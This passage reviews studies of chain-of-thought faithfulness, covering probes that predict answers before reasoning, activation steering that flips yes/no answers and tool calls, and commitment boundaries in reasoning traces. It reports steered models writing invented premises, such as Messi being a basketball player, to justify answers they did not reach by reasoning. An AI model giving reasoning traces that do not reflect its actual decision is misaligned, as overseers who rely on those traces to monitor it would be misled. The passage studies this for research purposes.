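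|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Removing the trace tests whether the model needs it to answer, while replacing it tests whether different text can change an answer that the model could reach alone. On anachronisms, the models rarely needed the trace but usually followed a wrong one.

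The share of answers that changed when the traces were removed probably understates how often the models needed them. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will repeat its earlier answer about half the time, so if 20% of answers changed, the model might have been guessing on 40% of the questions. Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers about sport, about what guessing would produce, even though a probe could predict its original answers before the trace with an AUROC of 0.96.

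Removing the trace also gave an odd result on logical deduction. Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its correct answers, even though having a trace had raised its accuracy from 72% to 83% in a separate test. The prompt in the removal test still included worked examples with their reasoning, which may have made the questions easier.

Cox and colleagues argue that early answers are hardest to read on logical deduction because the models work out the answers in the trace. The comparison between tasks only partly supports this, since traces helped almost as much with sport, where early answers were easier to read. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its trace (24 points) and had the most readable early answers (0.88). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its early answers were harder to read (0.69). It got only 62% of the questions right, so its answers may have been too erratic for any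 probe to predict.

### Pushing a model toward the other answer

Cox and colleagues then steered the models with the same formula as Esakkiraja and colleagues. They computed a direction, *w*, by subtracting the average hidden state before a "no" answer from the average before a "yes", both taken at the end of the prompt. They then added a positive or negative multiple of *w* to the hidden state at one layer for every token after the prompt.

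Any large enough push may scramble a model and change its answers. The control was therefore an equally strong push in a random direction *r* at right angles to *w*, so that *r* · *w* = 0 and ‖*r*‖ = ‖*w*‖. At high strengths, the control flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model were reduced to guessing. Pushing along *w* flipped more answers than the control for every model and task, and the gap was widest in the two largest models.

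After a flip, the trace sometimes contained an invented premise. In one example, a model first judged correctly that a sentence about Lionel Messi was implausible. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In another example, a model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were.

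GPT-5-mini classified the traces from a random sample of 200 flipped answers. In 47 traces, as in the Messi example, false premises supported the conclusion. In another 40, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. The most common result, found in 108 traces, was that at least one premise was false and the conclusion did not follow from the premises. When GPT-5-mini classified the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

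The written steps may have produced the answer in the Messi example, even though they look like narration. Steering could have made the model write that Messi played basketball, and the model could then have reasoned correctly from that claim. The limes example is better evidence that the written steps did not produce the answer, because nothing the model wrote supported its answer. But the steering continued while the model stated its answer, so it could have changed the choice of "yes" or "no" directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the answer in future tests.

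Steering also barely worked on GPT-OSS-20B, which is trained to reason at length, even for anachronisms, where a probe could predict its answer before the trace with an AUROC above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on what they write. The steering method may also not suit this model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the model out of their steering tests because its architecture requires a different technique.

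### Pushing a model toward an action

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two models that do reason at length, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They report that steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions about tool calls, depending on the model and the set of questions. The table shows the results at the strongest setting, where each percentage is based on 100 cases.

| Model and questions | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
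|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the decisions, so the effect was specific to tool calls. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering also switched which tool a model called in 56% to 78% of the test pairs across eight models.

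In one case, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Qwen normally searched for one immediately. When steered against calling a tool, it wrote nearly three times as much, including text questioning whether the search needed a state as well as a city, and finally asked the user for more details. When Qwen was steered toward a call on the When2Call questions, two other models used as judges gave matching classifications for 58 of the flipped cases. In 53 of these, they classified the trace as justifying the call with facts, default settings or user wishes that Qwen had invented.

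These traces look like justifications for a decision caused by the steering. But Qwen was easier to steer when it wrote a trace. On When2Call, the strongest steering produced a tool call in 62% of cases with a trace and 29% without one. If the trace only described a decision that was already final, we would expect these figures to be similar. Some of the effect may have come through the text, with each slightly slanted sentence making the next one more slanted. But a trace also gives the researchers many more tokens to steer, which could explain the difference on its own.

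Even without steering, some decisions probably changed while the model was writing, since the probe's predictions before the trace and at the end matched in just over 80% of cases. As in Cox and colleagues' study, the steering also stayed on throughout the response, so it could have affected the call directly.

### Why correctness is harder to steer

Steering can push a model toward "yes" or toward a tool call. Attempts to push one toward being right have mostly failed. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* took the direction *ŵ* that its probe associated with errors, scaled to length 1, and subtracted it from the hidden states as the model wrote:

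*h*′ = *h* − α(*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*

The product *h* · *ŵ* measures how far the hidden state already points toward error. With α = 1, the formula completely removes the hidden state's component in that direction, and a larger α reverses it.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 53% of problems right without steering and at most 56% with it. At the highest steering strength, its accuracy fell to 47%. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 60% to 64%. Asking the models to check and correct their solutions lowered accuracy by three points, while asking only after wrong answers raised it by one point.

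The researchers also copied hidden states from correct traces into new attempts at the same problems. In the smaller model, this cut accuracy from 65% to 35%. Mixing the copied states equally with the attempt's own states cut it to zero. Since the mixture did more harm than a full replacement, it probably disrupted the model so badly that we can learn little about the error signal from this test.

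Subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems that the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes solved, an exception to the paper's conclusion that nothing worked. These percentages would match 5 and 7 correct answers out of 15, so the improvement could easily be luck.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, searched more thoroughly for a useful direction, in a model with only 3 million parameters. They trained it on a puzzle in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target. To make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, the player can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. The model writes each move and can go back when it reaches a dead end. From early in the trace, probes could predict better than chance whether the model would succeed, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. But no direction consistently improved its play,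 even when optimised to make correct answers more likely.

This might happen because "yes" is the same answer on every question where it is right, so one direction can push toward it. In arithmetic, the right answer changes with the question. It is 408 for 17 × 24 and 437 for 19 × 23, and a single direction for correctness contains neither number. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares its probe to a thermometer, which can measure a fever without being able to cure it.

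Bulut cites that study, along with the problem of difficulty, as a reason for caution about correctness probes. If the signal that predicts success doesn't affect the outcome, it can't settle the outcome early. But the failure to steer the outcome through that signal doesn't show that the written steps settle it instead.

### The commitment boundary

Boppana and colleagues found that some answers settle long before a trace ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence where this happens. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence *p*ᵢ after sentence *i*, using the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary *i** is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

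*i** = argmaxᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose confidence is 0.20 before the trace and then 0.22, 0.25, 0.85 and 0.90 after successive sentences. The boundary is the third sentence, which raises confidence by 0.60. The boundary can differ from the point after which the forced answer stops changing, but Scalena and colleagues found that the answer usually stayed the same after the boundary.

The jump was often abrupt. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The position of the boundary depended heavily on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the trace for Gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the set of problems. For Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, stopping when a probe detected the boundary would have saved a median of 48% of the tokens, so the boundary probably fell in the first half of most traces.

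Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had helped. They left out problems that the model could solve without a trace, and traces that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The results therefore show where the answer appears in a useful trace, not how often traces are useful. They would have excluded traces for any problem that the model recognised and could answer at once.

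#### Changing the numbers

To test whether the text on each side of the boundary mattered, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, raising or lowering each one by 1 to 5. They then forced the model to answer and checked whether the result matched the original answer.

| Numbers altered | Same answer, altered before the boundary | Same answer, altered after the boundary |
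|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Altering the earlier numbers did far more damage than altering the later ones, so the model was clearly using them. But the two conditions differed in more than the position of the changes. When Scalena and colleagues altered the earlier part, they deleted everything after the boundary. When they altered the later part, they left the earlier part intact, and the model could get the answer from that alone. A fairer test would also have altered the earlier part while leaving the later part intact.

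It is also unclear how the earlier numbers affected the answer. The boundary sentence may be where the model first writes its result. If that sentence said 204 and the researchers changed it to 207, the model could copy 207 as its answer even if it had calculated 204 internally. Researchers could test this more directly by altering a number several steps before the result and letting the model write the remaining steps, which is closer to what Lanham and colleagues did.

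Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning they have little or no effect on the answer. The second row of the table doesn't fit this well, because altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The model was still reading that part of the trace, even if it would have reached the same answer without it. Scalena and colleagues caution that these steps may have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

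#### Guesses the model abandoned

Before the boundary, the models often gave a confident answer that they later dropped. About 41% of GPT-OSS-20B's MATH-500 traces contained at least one such answer, and the model gave these answers an average probability of 0.69. The median trace length was 428 tokens with no dropped answers, 609 with one, and 904 with two or more.

These changes are hard to explain if the model had its final answer from the start and only narrated afterwards. However, some abandoned guesses may be intermediate results rather than final answers that the model reconsidered. A model interrupted just after writing 340 on the way to 408 may answer 340 because that is the latest number it has. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to pass through the same guesses at similar points, which fits this explanation. The model would then be partway through a calculation when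 forced to answer, which would also be evidence that it did not have the final answer from the start.

### Whether a partial trace is worth keeping

Bulut asked what a partial trace is worth compared with a fresh start. The experiment used two small models and 89 MATH problems, giving 178 combinations of model and problem. At various points in a trace, Bulut had the model continue from the text so far, with up to 1,024 more tokens for reasoning. For comparison, the model started the problem again with as many tokens as the partial trace and its continuation had together. If the partial trace is *t* tokens long and the continuation can use *B* more,

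advantage = success rate when continuing for *B* tokens − success rate when restarting with *t* + *B* tokens

So if a model continues from a 2,048-token trace, the matching restart gets 3,072 tokens.

In nine cases with long partial traces, the matching budget fell within the range Bulut tested. Continuing did better than restarting in all nine, by a median of 31 percentage points. In four more cases, the matching budget was 9,216 tokens, but Bulut's largest restart was 8,192. Compared with that slightly smaller restart, continuing did better in two cases and tied in the other two.

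This is good evidence that the written steps contain progress toward the answer. The model continued from only the problem and the words written so far, so any advantage had to come through those words. Extra forward passes can't explain the advantage, because both attempts had the same total number of tokens. But all 13 partial traces came from one model, Ministral-3, and Bulut chose them because continuing from their last tested point usually succeeded. This selection favours them somewhat, because a fresh start may take a wrong approach. Some of the traces may also have already stated the answer, so the model only had to repeat it.

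Bulut also counted how often a model needed its partial trace. A case counted if continuing the trace succeeded at least three-quarters of the time and beat the matching restart by at least 50 percentage points, on a problem that a 4,096-token restart did not reliably solve. Only one of the 178 cases met these criteria, but such cases may be less rare than this suggests. In 84 cases, continuing never reached the required success rate, and in another 43 it reached that rate within about 16 tokens, when little of the trace had been written.

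The two findings fit together if partial work saves computation. Suppose a solution takes about 5,000 tokens and the model has already written 4,000 useful ones. Another 1,024 are enough to finish. A restart with 5,024 tokens has to repeat the first 4,000 and will run out if the model spends long on a wrong approach. With 8,192 tokens, the model can make a mistake, recover and still finish. The partial trace reduces the number of new tokens needed, but the model could have written everything in it again.

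The restarts with a larger limit support this explanation. With up to 8,192 tokens, restarting succeeded at least three-quarters of the time in 11 of the 13 cases, and did as well as continuing in nine. Bulut argues that the sharp transitions found by Scalena and colleagues also mark states that a fresh start can nearly always reach with the same total number of tokens. That claim is stronger than the nine exact comparisons support, because the fresh start did worse in all of them when the totals were equal.

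A model that restarts also writes a new trace. Bulut's count therefore shows that a model can usually replace one partial trace with another, but it doesn't show that the model could have solved the problem without writing one.
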